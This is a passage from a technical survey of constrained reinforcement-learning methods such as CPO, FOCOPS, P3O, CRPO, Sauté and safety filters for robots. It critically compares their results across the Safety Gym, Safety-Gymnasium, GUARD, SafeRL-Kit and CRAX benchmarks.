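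In practice, according to *TRC* (2023), CPO approximates its update by replacing the objective and the safety constraint with linear functions and the KL condition with a quadratic one. It also estimates every advantage from a limited batch of data. An untrained policy may exceed the safety limit by so much that no policy in the trust region satisfies it. The update then has no solution, and the programmer needs a separate rule to reduce the violation first.

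In Ray and colleagues' experiments, these errors kept CPO from meeting the limit on nearly all of Safety Gym's constrained environments, which contradicted the earlier results of Achiam and colleagues. (Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers.) Ray and colleagues note that CPO recalculates its penalty coefficient from scratch at every update, and this may explain part of the failure. Suppose each update leaves the cost 10 higher than predicted. At a cost of 35, CPO would choose an update predicted to lower it to the limit of 25, but the cost would stay at 35. A Lagrange multiplier would keep rising as long as the measured cost exceeded the limit, whatever the cause.

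*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) splits CPO's update into two steps. The first improves the reward within the trust region and ignores the cost. The second moves the result to the closest policy that meets the constraint. Like CPO, the method must predict the cost of policies it has not run, so its second step can miss the limit for the same reasons.

### FOCOPS

CPO is also laborious to compute, because it has to invert a large matrix that describes how the network's weights affect its action probabilities. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) avoids this by setting the network aside for a moment. It looks for the best update among all possible policies, whether or not a network could represent them, and this problem has a nearly explicit solution:

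$$\pi^*(a\,|\,s) = \frac{\pi_k(a\,|\,s)}{Z(s)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, $\lambda$ is again the weight on cost, and $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves. Suppose a robot in front of a hazard zone is equally likely to drive on or to turn. Driving on has an advantage of 1 for both reward and cost, and turning has −1 for both. With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the probability of driving on rises to 88 per cent. It stays at 50 per cent with $\lambda = 1$ and falls to 12 per cent with $\lambda = 2$. Doubling $\beta$ makes both shifts smaller.

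FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$ as closely as it can on states from the current batch. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) calls the method extremely simple to implement because this step needs only ordinary gradients. It also gives an approximate upper bound on the worst constraint violation during training.

The formula for $\pi^*$ holds only if the current policy already meets the limit, as *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) states. At the start of training, the policy often exceeds the limit. Even when the condition holds, the network may not be able to represent $\pi^*$ exactly, and its approximation can be less safe. FOCOPS still depends on finding the right Lagrange multiplier, so *CSPO* describes it as a primal-dual method, a family that includes Lagrangian methods.

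### Penalties on the excess and switching

Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) has no price that rises and falls with every measurement. It trains on one objective,

$$\max_\theta\; \hat J_r(\theta) - \kappa\,\max\bigl(0,\; \hat J_c(\theta) - d\bigr)$$

where the hats mark estimates that use PPO's clipping and $\kappa$ is the penalty factor. Below the limit, the penalty is zero and the policy learns from reward alone. Above it, every further unit of cost loses $\kappa$ units of return.

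*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves that a finite penalty factor $\kappa$ is enough for the penalized problem to have the same solution as the constrained one. This is because the penalty has a sharp corner at the constraint limit, whereas a smooth penalty would need an infinitely large coefficient.

In the sine and cosine example from the introduction, no fixed weight on $\sin x$ gave the constrained answer. Penalising only the excess over a limit of 0.5 does, if the factor $\kappa$ is large enough. The objective to minimise becomes $\cos x + \kappa \max(0, \sin x - 0.5)$. For any $\kappa$ above about 1.73, its minimum is at $\arcsin 0.5$, the constrained answer. With $\kappa = 1$, the minimum is still at the unsafe end, $\pi/2$.

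Nobody knows in advance how large the penalty coefficient must be for a robot. Tomilin and colleagues describe P3O as gradually raising the coefficient while the policy exceeds the safety limit, so users don't have to guess it.

The proof concerns the best solution of the problem, but gradient training of a network may stop at a worse one. Noise can also make the penalty inconsistent between updates. If the true cost is exactly 25 and the batch estimates scatter evenly around it, about half of all updates carry the full penalty and the rest carry none. Zhang and colleagues bound the worst-case error from using sampled episodes, but this does not remove the error.

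CRPO drops the multiplier and the penalty altogether. At each update it checks whether the estimated cost is within the limit and works on only one of the two aims:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \begin{cases} \;\;\,\eta\,\nabla J_r(\theta_k) & \text{if } \hat J_c \le d \\ -\eta\,\nabla J_c(\theta_k) & \text{if } \hat J_c > d \end{cases}$$

With the costs from the earlier example, 60, 40, 15 and 30, CRPO would reduce cost twice, improve reward once and then reduce cost again. It has no penalty weight to tune, and its only lag is the time it takes to measure the cost. But a reward step ignores cost, so a policy with a cost of 24 can end up far over the limit after one update.

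*CRPO* (2020) extends its proof to neural networks by treating the network as almost linear around its initial weights. One of the resulting error terms shrinks with the fourth root of the network's width, so a network with 256 units per layer would need 4,096 to halve it. Policies in Safety Gym experiments typically have 256 or fewer units per layer, and a network that learns useful features moves well away from its initial weights.

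### Sauté and the remaining budget

All the methods so far constrain the average cost over episodes, and none of their policies observes how much cost the current episode has accumulated. A robot with 20 units of its allowance left could cut through a hazard zone that adds 10 units of cost, while a robot in the same position with 5 units left should go around. A policy that observes only its surroundings has to treat the two situations alike.

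Sauté adds this remaining budget, $z$, to the observation. Without discounting, the budget and the reward follow these rules:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t, \qquad \tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0 \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0\end{cases}$$

Once the budget is below zero, the agent receives a penalty $n$ at every step instead of the task reward. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO can then train on the new reward $\tilde r$, with the budget as an extra input to the network.

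In theory, as $n$ grows, the best policy for this new problem keeps every episode within the limit with probability 1, provided that some policy can. In practice, $n$ is finite. Neural networks also tend to smooth out abrupt changes like the one at zero budget, so a policy with 1 unit of budget left may behave much like one with 5.

*Saute RL* includes results from training the Car robot on a Goal task. Under PID-Lagrangian, the average cost was 13.7, but one episode in ten had a cost of about 48 or more. Under Sauté, the average was 0.22, and at least 99 per cent of episodes had no cost. Returns were similar, at 2.91 for PID-Lagrangian and 2.81 for Sauté. Sauté removed most of the costly episodes on this task, but those that remained must have had an average cost of at least 22, because at most one episode in a hundred produced the entire average of 0.22.

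### Correcting single actions

Instead of changing what the policy learns, a designer can check each action just before the robot carries it out. Safety Layer, from 2018, replaces an unsafe action with the closest one that a learned model predicts to be safe. The model estimates how the action will change a safety signal, such as closeness to a wall, over the next step:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\,\lVert a - \pi(s)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a \le C$$

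Here $c(s)$ is the current signal, $g(s)$ is a network's estimate of how strongly each part of the action affects it, and $C$ is the limit on the signal. Suppose the signal is 0.7, the limit is 0.9, and a forward command of $a$ adds $0.5a$. A command of 0.8 would raise the signal to 1.1, so the layer reduces the command to 0.4.

The signal would never pass the limit if the model were exact and a safe action were always available. But the model assumes that an action has a proportional effect within one step, and a network's estimate of that effect can be wrong in situations the robot has rarely met. Looking one step ahead is also not enough for anything heavy, because a fast car may already be unable to stop before a wall when the next step still looks safe.

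Ray and colleagues warn that the choice of action units affects methods that pick the "closest" safe action. If a designer rescales the Point robot's turning command but not its driving command, the closest safe action can change from braking to swerving, even though the robot and the wall are the same.

Recovery RL accounts for risk further ahead and uses two policies. The task policy learns to maximize reward, and the recovery policy learns only to get away from danger. A critic estimates the risk that the task policy's proposed action will lead to a violation later. If the risk is below a threshold, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the recovery policy's action.

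With two policies, no single network has to trade reward against cost. But the method's safety depends on how accurately the critic estimates risk, and the critic has to learn from examples of violations. In Recovery RL, it learns from a stored set of these examples before task training starts, so it may underestimate the risk in situations unlike them.

### Safety filters and the 2025 optimality result

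*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) proves that repeatedly overruling an agent need not worsen the policy it learns in the long run, although critics of such interventions argue that it will. The paper replaces the cost limit with a stricter requirement that the agent avoid failure states, such as collisions, with probability 1.

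Failure can become unavoidable before it happens, as when a fast car is one metre from a wall. Oh and colleagues therefore work with $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states from which some way of acting avoids failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in $\Omega^*$. A perfect safety filter $\phi$ leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

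Their theorem says that training any policy with a perfect filter in place has three consequences:

1. The agent stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered problem.
3. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered problem, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails.

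The proof of the third claim rests on a comparison of choices. Suppose a robot can brake, turn or drive on, that only driving on is unsafe, and that the filter replaces it with braking. The agent still chooses among three commands, but they have just two possible effects, braking and turning, which are exactly the safe actions. In symbols, for any estimate $V$ of the value of the next state $s'$,

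$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\bigl\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \bigr\} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\bigl\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \bigr\}$$

where the next state on the left follows from the filtered action. The two sides define the best achievable value in the filtered problem and in the original safe problem. Since they are equal at every state, the two problems have the same best value. (For infinite sets of actions, the proof uses a supremum instead of a maximum.)

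The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and does not change over time, that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that $\Omega^*$ is not empty, and that the rewards are bounded and the rules of the environment fixed. It also places technical conditions on the sets of states and actions. These assumptions leave the hardest part of the problem to whoever builds the filter. In traffic, the largest safe set may well be empty, because no state is safe forever if other drivers have any chance of ramming the car wherever it goes. The second claim depends on the conditions of existing convergence proofs, which do not cover the deep networks that people use in practice.

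The theorem also compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never fails, which is not the usual standard. A policy allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode may earn more reward than either, so the result does not show that the filtered agent would match the scores in a Safety Gym table.

#### The Safety-Gymnasium experiment

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with the Car robot on modified versions of Goal and Circle. In their Goal task, the goal, four pillars and a surrounding wall stayed in place across episodes, and only the robot's starting position varied. In Circle, the robot had to drive fast around a circle inside a fixed square wall. Touching a pillar or crossing the wall counted as a violation and ended the episode.

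Exact methods for computing $\Omega^*$ fail beyond about six continuous dimensions, while the robot observes 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a separate safety policy for 2 million steps and built two filters from it. The value-based filter uses a network to estimate whether the current situation is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the safety policy, and allows the action only if the robot can stop without a violation.

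They trained SAC with each filter and compared it with CPO and unfiltered SAC, using five training seeds per method. Training ran for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. The rollout-based filter recorded no violations on either task. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle.

The filters did not reduce the return. On Goal, both filtered agents did at least as well as the others, and CPO caught up only with much longer training. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster than all the others and ended with the highest return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed repeatedly drives an unfiltered robot into the wall, and that each crash ends an episode the robot could have learned from.

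The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy. The safety policy was trained first, for 20 times as long as the task policy on Goal, and the reported totals exclude any violations during that training. On a real robot, those violations would count too.

The rollout-based filter also needs a simulator that predicts the robot's motion accurately, and in this experiment the test environment and the simulator were the same. The filter's guarantee depends on a stationary robot being safe, as it is in these rooms. The guarantee would not hold in the Button tasks, where moving objects can hit a stopped robot.

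The comparison with CPO is weak. CPO is designed to keep average cost below a limit, so counting violations does not measure whether it succeeded. Oh and colleagues state that all methods had the same model capacity, but their appendix lists two layers of 64 units for CPO's network and two layers of 256 for the SAC networks. The comparison with unfiltered SAC is fairer, and it supports the claim that a good filter need not harm learning in a room with a fixed layout.

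### Forecasting violations

Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning (SRPL) can be added to any constrained method above that trains a policy network. It gives the policy a forecast of how soon the next violation is likely to occur. The base method's Lagrange multiplier, trust region or penalty still enforces the limit.

The forecasting network described by Keswani and Bhattacharyya learns from labels assigned after each episode. The program goes through the steps from last to first and labels each with the number of steps until the next violation, up to a maximum called the safety horizon. It then groups the labels into bins. If a car crashes at step 5, steps 0 to 5 are labeled 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. With bins of two steps and a horizon of six, these labels fall into bins 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

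The network learns to predict the probability of each bin from the car's observation. Its loss is the average of $-\log S(y\,|\,s)$, where $S(y\,|\,s)$ is the probability it gave to the correct bin $y$ in state $s$. The program adds these probabilities to the observation, so the policy receives both the sensor readings and a forecast, such as a 70 per cent chance of a violation within the next two steps. A copy of the network, updated only occasionally, supplies the forecasts so that the policy's inputs don't shift at every update.

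In principle, the policy could learn to infer the same danger from the lidar alone, but without the forecast it would have to learn this from the cost signal, which is zero at most steps. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added SRPL to five constrained methods on recorded street scenes, and the effect depended on the method and the dataset.

SRPL offers no safety guarantee of its own. Its forecasts reflect the policies that produced the stored episodes, including early, poorly performing ones, so they can overstate the danger for a policy that has since learned to brake. The binning rule also puts steps with no violation ahead into the last bin, along with steps whose violation is still some way off. In the example, a crash four steps away and no crash at all get the same label. Smaller bins make this overlap less important.

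Each forecast took 52 milliseconds on average, which Keswani and Bhattacharyya consider a minimal overhead for real-time driving. For a controller that acts ten times a second, it would take up more than half of the 100 milliseconds between actions.

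## What comparisons within one environment found

Much of the evidence on constrained methods comes from training several methods in one environment and testing the resulting policies on new layouts from the same generator.

### Safety Gym's baselines

In 2019, Ray and colleagues ran five methods on all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, with three training seeds each and a cost limit of 25. The table gives each method's averages as fractions of PPO's score.

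| Method | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed 97 per cent of PPO's excess cost but kept only 24 per cent of its return. CPO removed about 41 per cent of the excess cost and kept 78 per cent of the return. The ranking rule puts CPO below both Lagrangian methods because it didn't meet the cost limit. The rule doesn't rank the Lagrangian methods against each other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

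The Lagrangian methods kept a much smaller share of return when hazards were denser. PPO-Lagrangian earned 35 per cent of PPO's return at level 1 and 13 per cent at level 2, and TRPO-Lagrangian fell from 51 to 15 per cent.

The choice of robot mattered even more. With Point and Car, PPO-Lagrangian kept more than a third of PPO's return. With the four-legged Doggo, it got almost no return and TRPO-Lagrangian kept 5 per cent, although these runs were ten times as long. Ordinary PPO learned to walk to goals with Doggo, and the Lagrangian methods learned to avoid hazards with the simpler robots. The difficulty was learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time, probably because a robot penalised for most of its early movements has little incentive to keep moving.

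With Doggo, CPO achieved 55 per cent of PPO's return and exceeded the cost limit by 7 per cent more than PPO did, even though PPO is not designed to limit cost.

These results contradicted the original CPO paper, in which CPO had enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues infer that Safety Gym is harder than the environments in the earlier tests. But they also left out a learned failure predictor, which the CPO paper had used to shape the cost so that the agent received a warning before an unsafe event. They tuned every method by hand and caution against reading the results as the best each one can do.

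### Sixteen algorithms in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments, using their own library, SafePO. Their single-robot results cover PPO and eight constrained methods on 20 level-1 navigation tasks and six Velocity tasks. They give return as a fraction of PPO's and cost as a multiple of the limit, which is 25 per episode.

The Velocity tasks were fairly easy. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 98 per cent lower than PPO's and its return was 45 per cent lower, and the other methods had similar returns. Every constrained method met the cost limit on average across the six tasks, although three exceeded it on one or two tasks.

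On the navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often, 14 times out of 20. The projection method CUP met it 11 times, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian eight times each, and FOCOPS seven. Ji and colleagues link the difference between these tasks and the speed-limit tasks to randomness. A speed limit is the same in every episode, whereas the hazards in most navigation tasks move at each reset, and costs on those tasks swung much more during training.

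PPO-Lagrangian's 14 successes include more robots that hardly did anything. With Doggo, it kept 1 per cent of PPO's return on Button, 5 per cent on Goal and 9 per cent on Push, and incurred almost no cost. The exception was Circle, where Doggo kept 77 per cent of the return at about half the permitted cost, so the method can produce safe walking on some tasks.

The comparison also partly supports the controllers described in the previous section. A PID version of the Lagrangian method spent less of its training far above the limit than the ordinary version did, while earning similar rewards. By the end of training, however, it met the limit on only nine of the 20 navigation tasks.

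On Safety Gym's level 1 tasks, CPO had a normalised violation of 0.757, compared with 0.024 for TRPO-Lagrangian. This gap largely disappeared in Ji and colleagues' 20 navigation tasks, where the average cost was 1.32 times the limit for CPO and 1.23 times for TRPO-Lagrangian. Differences in the code explain at least part of the change. For four navigation tasks, Ji and colleagues also report results from OpenAI's original implementation, in which CPO's cost averaged 2.8 times the limit and TRPO-Lagrangian's 0.9 times. With the SafePO library, the figures for the same tasks were 1.5 and 1.1.

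Other methods varied between libraries too:

| Method and task | SafePO: return, cost | Other code: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 0.47, 1.50 | 0.66, 0.77 (OpenAI) |
| CPO, PointButton1 | 0.12, 1.61 | 0.70, 3.01 (OpenAI) |
| CPO, Humanoid Velocity | 0.71, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.19 (OpenAI) |
| FOCOPS, CarButton1 | 0.04, 1.21 | 0.53, 6.02 (original authors) |

Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO matches or beats the other implementations. They compare implementations by the ratio of average return to average cost, which keeps rising as cost falls further below the limit. The usual rule gives no advantage for lowering cost further once a policy is within the limit, and under that rule their conclusion is less clearly supported. In this comparison, OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on both Point tasks, while SafePO's version exceeded it on both.

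Reporting a method's return as a percentage of PPO's can understate how much a constraint reduces return if PPO has learned badly. On PointPush1, RCPO, a relative of the Lagrangian methods, earned 5.3 times PPO's return and still met the limit. PPO has no limit to meet and could have found the same policy, so the figure mostly reflects a poor PPO run.

### GUARD and a target of zero

In GUARD's experiments, Zhao and colleagues set a stricter target cost of zero and compared TRPO with seven constrained methods on 72 combinations of robot, task and obstacle. Every method used the same TRPO core and the same small network, so differences in the results should come mainly from how each handles cost.

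A target of zero changes how some of these methods work. The Lagrange multiplier, which weights the cost penalty, changes by an amount proportional to $J_c - d$. If $d = 0$ and costs are never negative, that amount is never negative, so the multiplier never falls. TRPO-IPO adds a barrier term proportional to $\log(d - J_c)$, which is undefined when $d = 0$. Its code must therefore depart from the formula, which may be one reason it came last among the methods in its group.

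Neither the Lagrangian methods nor CPO nor PCPO reliably reached zero violations. On four representative combinations, the Lagrangian methods were the safest on average but lost the most reward with complex robots. CPO and PCPO earned about as much reward as TRPO but did more harm with complex robots. The two methods that correct individual actions, Safety Layer and USL, were the least safe.

Elsewhere in the same paper, however, Zhao and colleagues state that action correction reduces cost better than the other approaches. Their results differ by type of robot, so an average depends on how many of each type it includes, which may explain both statements. With robot arms, the correcting methods did well on reward and safety, while the Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task. With the four-legged Ant, the correcting methods failed to learn safe behaviour. Safety Layer assumes that the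 change in cost is proportional to the action, which was accurate enough for the drone and the three-joint arm but not for Ant's legs.

Zhao and colleagues also report that most methods became safer when "ghosts", which pursue the robot, replaced fixed hazards. They measured safety by dividing each method's cost by TRPO's, which rose sharply with the ghosts. For example, if TRPO's cost rises from 50 to 100 and a constrained method's from 20 to 30, the ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.3 even though the robot does more harm. The result supports the narrower claim that constrained methods handled pursuing hazards better than TRPO did.

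### SafeRL-Kit on generated roads

SafeRL-Kit's comparison is closer to what driving requires, because the cost limit is 0.1 for most methods instead of 25. Zhang and colleagues tested Safety Layer, Recovery RL, a Lagrangian method, Feasible Actor-Critic (which learns a separate multiplier for each state) and their own Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO). EPO applies a fixed penalty to predicted cost above the limit, much like P3O. All five methods reuse stored driving experience, so they need less new driving.

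EPO's developers describe it as surprisingly effective and robust for driving tasks, but the settings may have helped. EPO applied a penalty factor of 5 from the start. The Lagrangian method's multiplier started at zero with a step size of 0.00001, so it would need about 50,000 updates to reach 5 if the predicted cost stayed 10 above the limit. There is a theoretical reason to raise the multiplier slowly, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of EPO's formula from the benefit of a strong penalty early in training.

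### The CRAX results

CRAX includes the largest of these comparisons. Tomilin and colleagues ran PPO and seven methods that account for cost on eight tasks at three levels. Each run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as long as Safety Gym's runs with the Point and Car robots. They used ten training seeds and averaged each final policy's scores over 128 test episodes.

The table reports safe results and wins, their two measures from the section on scoring. The third column is a recount of their detailed results with the cut-off relaxed to 27.

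| Method | Safe, cost below 25 | Safe, cost up to 27 | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 (12%) | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 (50%) | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 (96%) | 24 | 2 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 19 (79%) | 24 | 1 |
| Sauté | 6 (25%) | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 (71%) | 21 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 (83%) | 23 | 6 |
| CRPO | 14 (58%) | 21 | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit most often but ranked first only twice. Extra caution does not fully explain its low rewards. On the hardest Push task, it earned a reward of 5.8 at a cost of 24.9, while FOCOPS earned 40.8 at a cost of 24.3, and both costs were just under the limit.

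FOCOPS did well at navigation but poorly at walking. It ranked first on all three levels of Push. On the easiest task in which a two-legged robot steps between hazard zones, however, it earned a reward of 877, compared with 8,974 for PPO-Lagrangian. Nine of its 20 safe results come from three walking tasks on which it earned little reward at any level.

Some wins are little evidence that a method works well. On the hardest version of the task where a six-legged robot must keep feet off the ground, P3O won with a reward of 0.1 because every other safe method earned 0.0. PPO earned 15.6 on that task without accounting for the constraint. PPO's two wins came on tasks where it happened to stay below the limit.

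In CRAX, Sauté was safe on a quarter of the tasks and incurred a cost of about 94 on the easiest Goal task. This conflicts with its developers' own test, where at least 99 per cent of episodes on one Goal task had no cost. Tomilin and colleagues traced much of this to the discount factor on Sauté's safety budget. With a factor of 0.95, the method ignored the constraint and incurred costs between 84 and 102 on three tasks. Raising the factor to 0.999 brought costs within the limit, but the method then earned little or no reward on two of the three. The best setting probably lies between these values and may differ from task to task.

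#### What a sharp cut-off does to the table

CRPO's score depends most on the exact cut-off. Seven of its ten failures had an average cost between 25.0 and 26.3, so its safe results would rise from 14 to 21 if the limit were 27. PID-Lagrangian's would rise from 19 to all 24. The counts for PPO, Sauté and the fixed penalty would stay the same, because their failures were far over the limit.

The winner changes on four of the 24 tasks. On the easiest Goal task, for example, PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS earned a higher reward, 37.2, but did not qualify because its cost was 25.1. A cost difference of 0.2 is far too small to distinguish two methods reliably with ten runs each.

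Letting every method exceed the limit of 25 by two would just make the limit 27. The problem is that an estimated cost is treated as exact. Reporting whether the cost's confidence interval lies below, above or across the limit would be more informative. The interval would often lie across the limit for methods designed to use their whole allowance. A designer who needs a firm guarantee could train these methods with a limit of 20 and test them against 25.

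#### Harm on the way to the final policy

The final scores hide differences in how the methods learned. For four of them, Tomilin and colleagues measured the average excess cost over training as a multiple of the limit:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\bigl(\hat C(t) - d,\; 0\bigr)\,dt$$

Here $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ training steps, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the start and end of training. A value of 0.5 means cost exceeded the limit by an average of 12.5. In this measure, unlike Safety Gym's cost rate, periods of low cost don't offset periods of high cost.

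P3O had the most wins, but it also had the highest excess on every level 1 task except Circle. In the task that limits a humanoid's speed, its excess averaged more than 25 over all of training, although its final policy met the limit comfortably. PID-Lagrangian had a smaller excess than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either of them broke the limit, which agrees with Safety-Gymnasium's findings and with the purpose of the controller. P3O's record may be acceptable for a robot that learns in a simulator, but PID-Lagrangian would be a better choice than P3O for one that learns in a warehouse, even with a lower final reward.

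#### Learning from images

All the CRAX results described so far use lidar and other numerical readings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four methods on 64 by 64 pixel colour images from a camera either on the robot or outside it. On five of the eight tasks at level 1, no method learned a meaningful policy.

PPO failed on those five tasks as well, so the constraint can't be the main cause of failure. On the other three (Goal, Push and Circle), every method earned less reward from images than from numerical readings, and the constrained methods met the limit less reliably. The outside camera gave the worst results, and no method using it learned to push the block.

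### Whether the rankings repeat

#### Training seeds

In Tomilin and colleagues' level 1 results, the half-width of the confidence interval was about 90 per cent of the average score with two seeds and about 40 per cent with three. Even with three seeds, the methods' intervals overlapped for most of training, so it was impossible to tell which method was ahead. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks but still about 30 per cent on the hardest.

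That puts many of Safety Gym's single-task results in doubt, such as comparisons between methods on PointGoal1 alone, because they also rest on three seeds. The averages over 18 environments are more reliable. If the errors in each environment were independent and about 40 per cent in size, the error in the average would be roughly $40/\sqrt{18} \approx 9$ per cent, which is too small to explain the gap between PPO-Lagrangian's 24 per cent of PPO's return and CPO's 78 per cent.

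CRAX shows how unstable three-seed results can be. For the tuning experiments, Tomilin and colleagues reran each method's standard settings with three seeds, for the same 500 million steps as in the main comparison. On the easiest arm task, PPO-Lagrangian earned 57 in the tuning runs and 100 in the main ones, and P3O earned 31 and 99. Sauté earned 25 in the tuning runs but 177 in the main comparison, where this was its only win. The listed settings are the same, so most likely some runs learn the task and others don't, although an unlisted difference could also be responsible.

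#### Tuning

CRAX's tuning experiments are the best evidence against reading much into its rankings. Tomilin and colleagues took their standard settings from software tuned for walking robots without safety constraints. They then varied one setting at a time on three level 1 tasks, with 300 million steps and three seeds.

One of these settings was PPO's clip, which determines how far an update can change the policy before further change stops improving the training objective. The main comparison used a clip of 0.3. FOCOPS does not have this setting.

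| Task | Three PPO-based methods, clip 0.3 | The same methods, clip 0.1 | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 34 | 37 | 37 |
| Push | 25–34 | 81–82 | 50 |
| Arm | 29–49 | 95–116 | 113 |

The three methods are PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and P3O. Reducing the clip to 0.1 raised their reward on Push to about 81, well above that of FOCOPS, and erased most or all of FOCOPS's lead on the other two tasks. Their costs stayed near or below 25. The comparison used only three seeds, but a gain this large in all three methods is unlikely to be luck.

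Reducing the setting that holds each new policy close to the old one also raised FOCOPS's reward on Push, from 53 to 71 in a longer run. That is still below 81, but neither side had a full search over combinations of settings. The experiments show that much of FOCOPS's advantage on Push came from the standard settings rather than from how the methods handle cost, but they don't establish which method is best there.

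Raising the bonus for random behaviour from 0.005 to 0.02 had a similar effect. On Push, it increased the reward of the three PPO-based methods to between 70 and 75 but reduced FOCOPS's from 50 to 29. A research group that tunes its own method and then, for fairness, uses the same settings for the other methods can therefore bias the ranking without intending to.

Cost was much less sensitive. For PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, it stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Goal and Push in all but one configuration. The exception, a PID controller with a weak proportional term, had a cost of 28.3 on Goal. Cost was less predictable on the arm task, where it reached 32.0 for PPO-Lagrangian without the bonus for randomness and 49.8 for P3O at the lowest learning rate.

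The multiplier's step size had a modest effect on safety. As it increased from 3 to 30, PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed between 24.5 and 25.2 on Goal and Push but rose from 24.0 to 28.3 on the arm task. (The step sizes are this large because the updates use cost per time step, which is small.) Reward on Push was 32 at a step size of 3, 39 at 10 and 24 at 30, but with only three seeds, these differences could be due to chance.

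A Lagrangian method seems to stay near its cost limit under ordinary tuning choices, at least on these tasks, but its reward depends heavily on settings unrelated to safety. A paper that reports a higher reward at equal cost therefore needs to show that it tuned the older methods as carefully as the new one.

#### A different cost limit

Nearly every result here depends on a limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each limit on every task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising the limit to 35 increased the reward.

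One would expect this if a robot first gives up the violations that help it least. It can stop clipping the edges of hazard zones with little delay, but reducing violations further means taking long detours or skipping goals. Each further cut then loses more reward than the last, so results at a limit of 25 will underestimate the reward lost at a limit near zero. The experiment covered only PPO-Lagrangian, so it doesn't show whether P3O or FOCOPS would keep its lead in reward at a limit of 15.

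### What holds across the suites

In separate comparisons on Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD and CRAX, Lagrangian methods were the most reliable at keeping cost down, but they often gave up a lot of reward to do it. The suites differ in their robots, code, training lengths and cost functions, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to any one setup. There were exceptions, such as TRPO-Lagrangian, which met the cost limit on fewer than half of the navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium.

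Finer rankings are less consistent across benchmarks. FOCOPS met the limit on 12 of 26 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and 20 of 24 in CRAX. PID-Lagrangian met it on more tasks than FOCOPS in Safety-Gymnasium but slightly fewer in CRAX. CPO was far less safe than TRPO-Lagrangian in one library and only slightly less safe in another. Someone choosing a method for a new robot would do better to test several with proper tuning than to pick the top-ranked one in a published table.

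Even a ranking that repeated would apply only to the conditions the methods trained in. In the main CRAX comparison, Tomilin and colleagues trained and tested the methods separately at each level, so PPO-Lagrangian's 96 per cent does not show how a policy trained among 12 hazards would perform among 20.

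## What tests on unseen roads, courses and robots found

A high score can mean very little when nothing in the test varies. If the robot, the goal and the hazard zones always start in the same places, and the simulated physics involves no chance, a program can replay the commands from one run that avoided the hazards, and the robot will follow the same path with its sensors switched off.

Such a recording can even beat the policy it came from. Suppose a policy chooses its actions partly at random and reaches the goal without touching a hazard in one run out of ten. The probability of at least one clean run in $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.9^k$, which is 96 per cent for 30 attempts. A script that replays the clean run then succeeds every time. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* with programs that operate a computer through its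 screen. On a benchmark with fixed starting states, a script that blindly repeated recorded clicks and keystrokes scored 71.1 per cent, slightly more than the 70.6 per cent scored by the AI model that had produced the recordings. On a benchmark that varied the starting states, the script scored only 6.9 per cent and the model 45.7 per cent.

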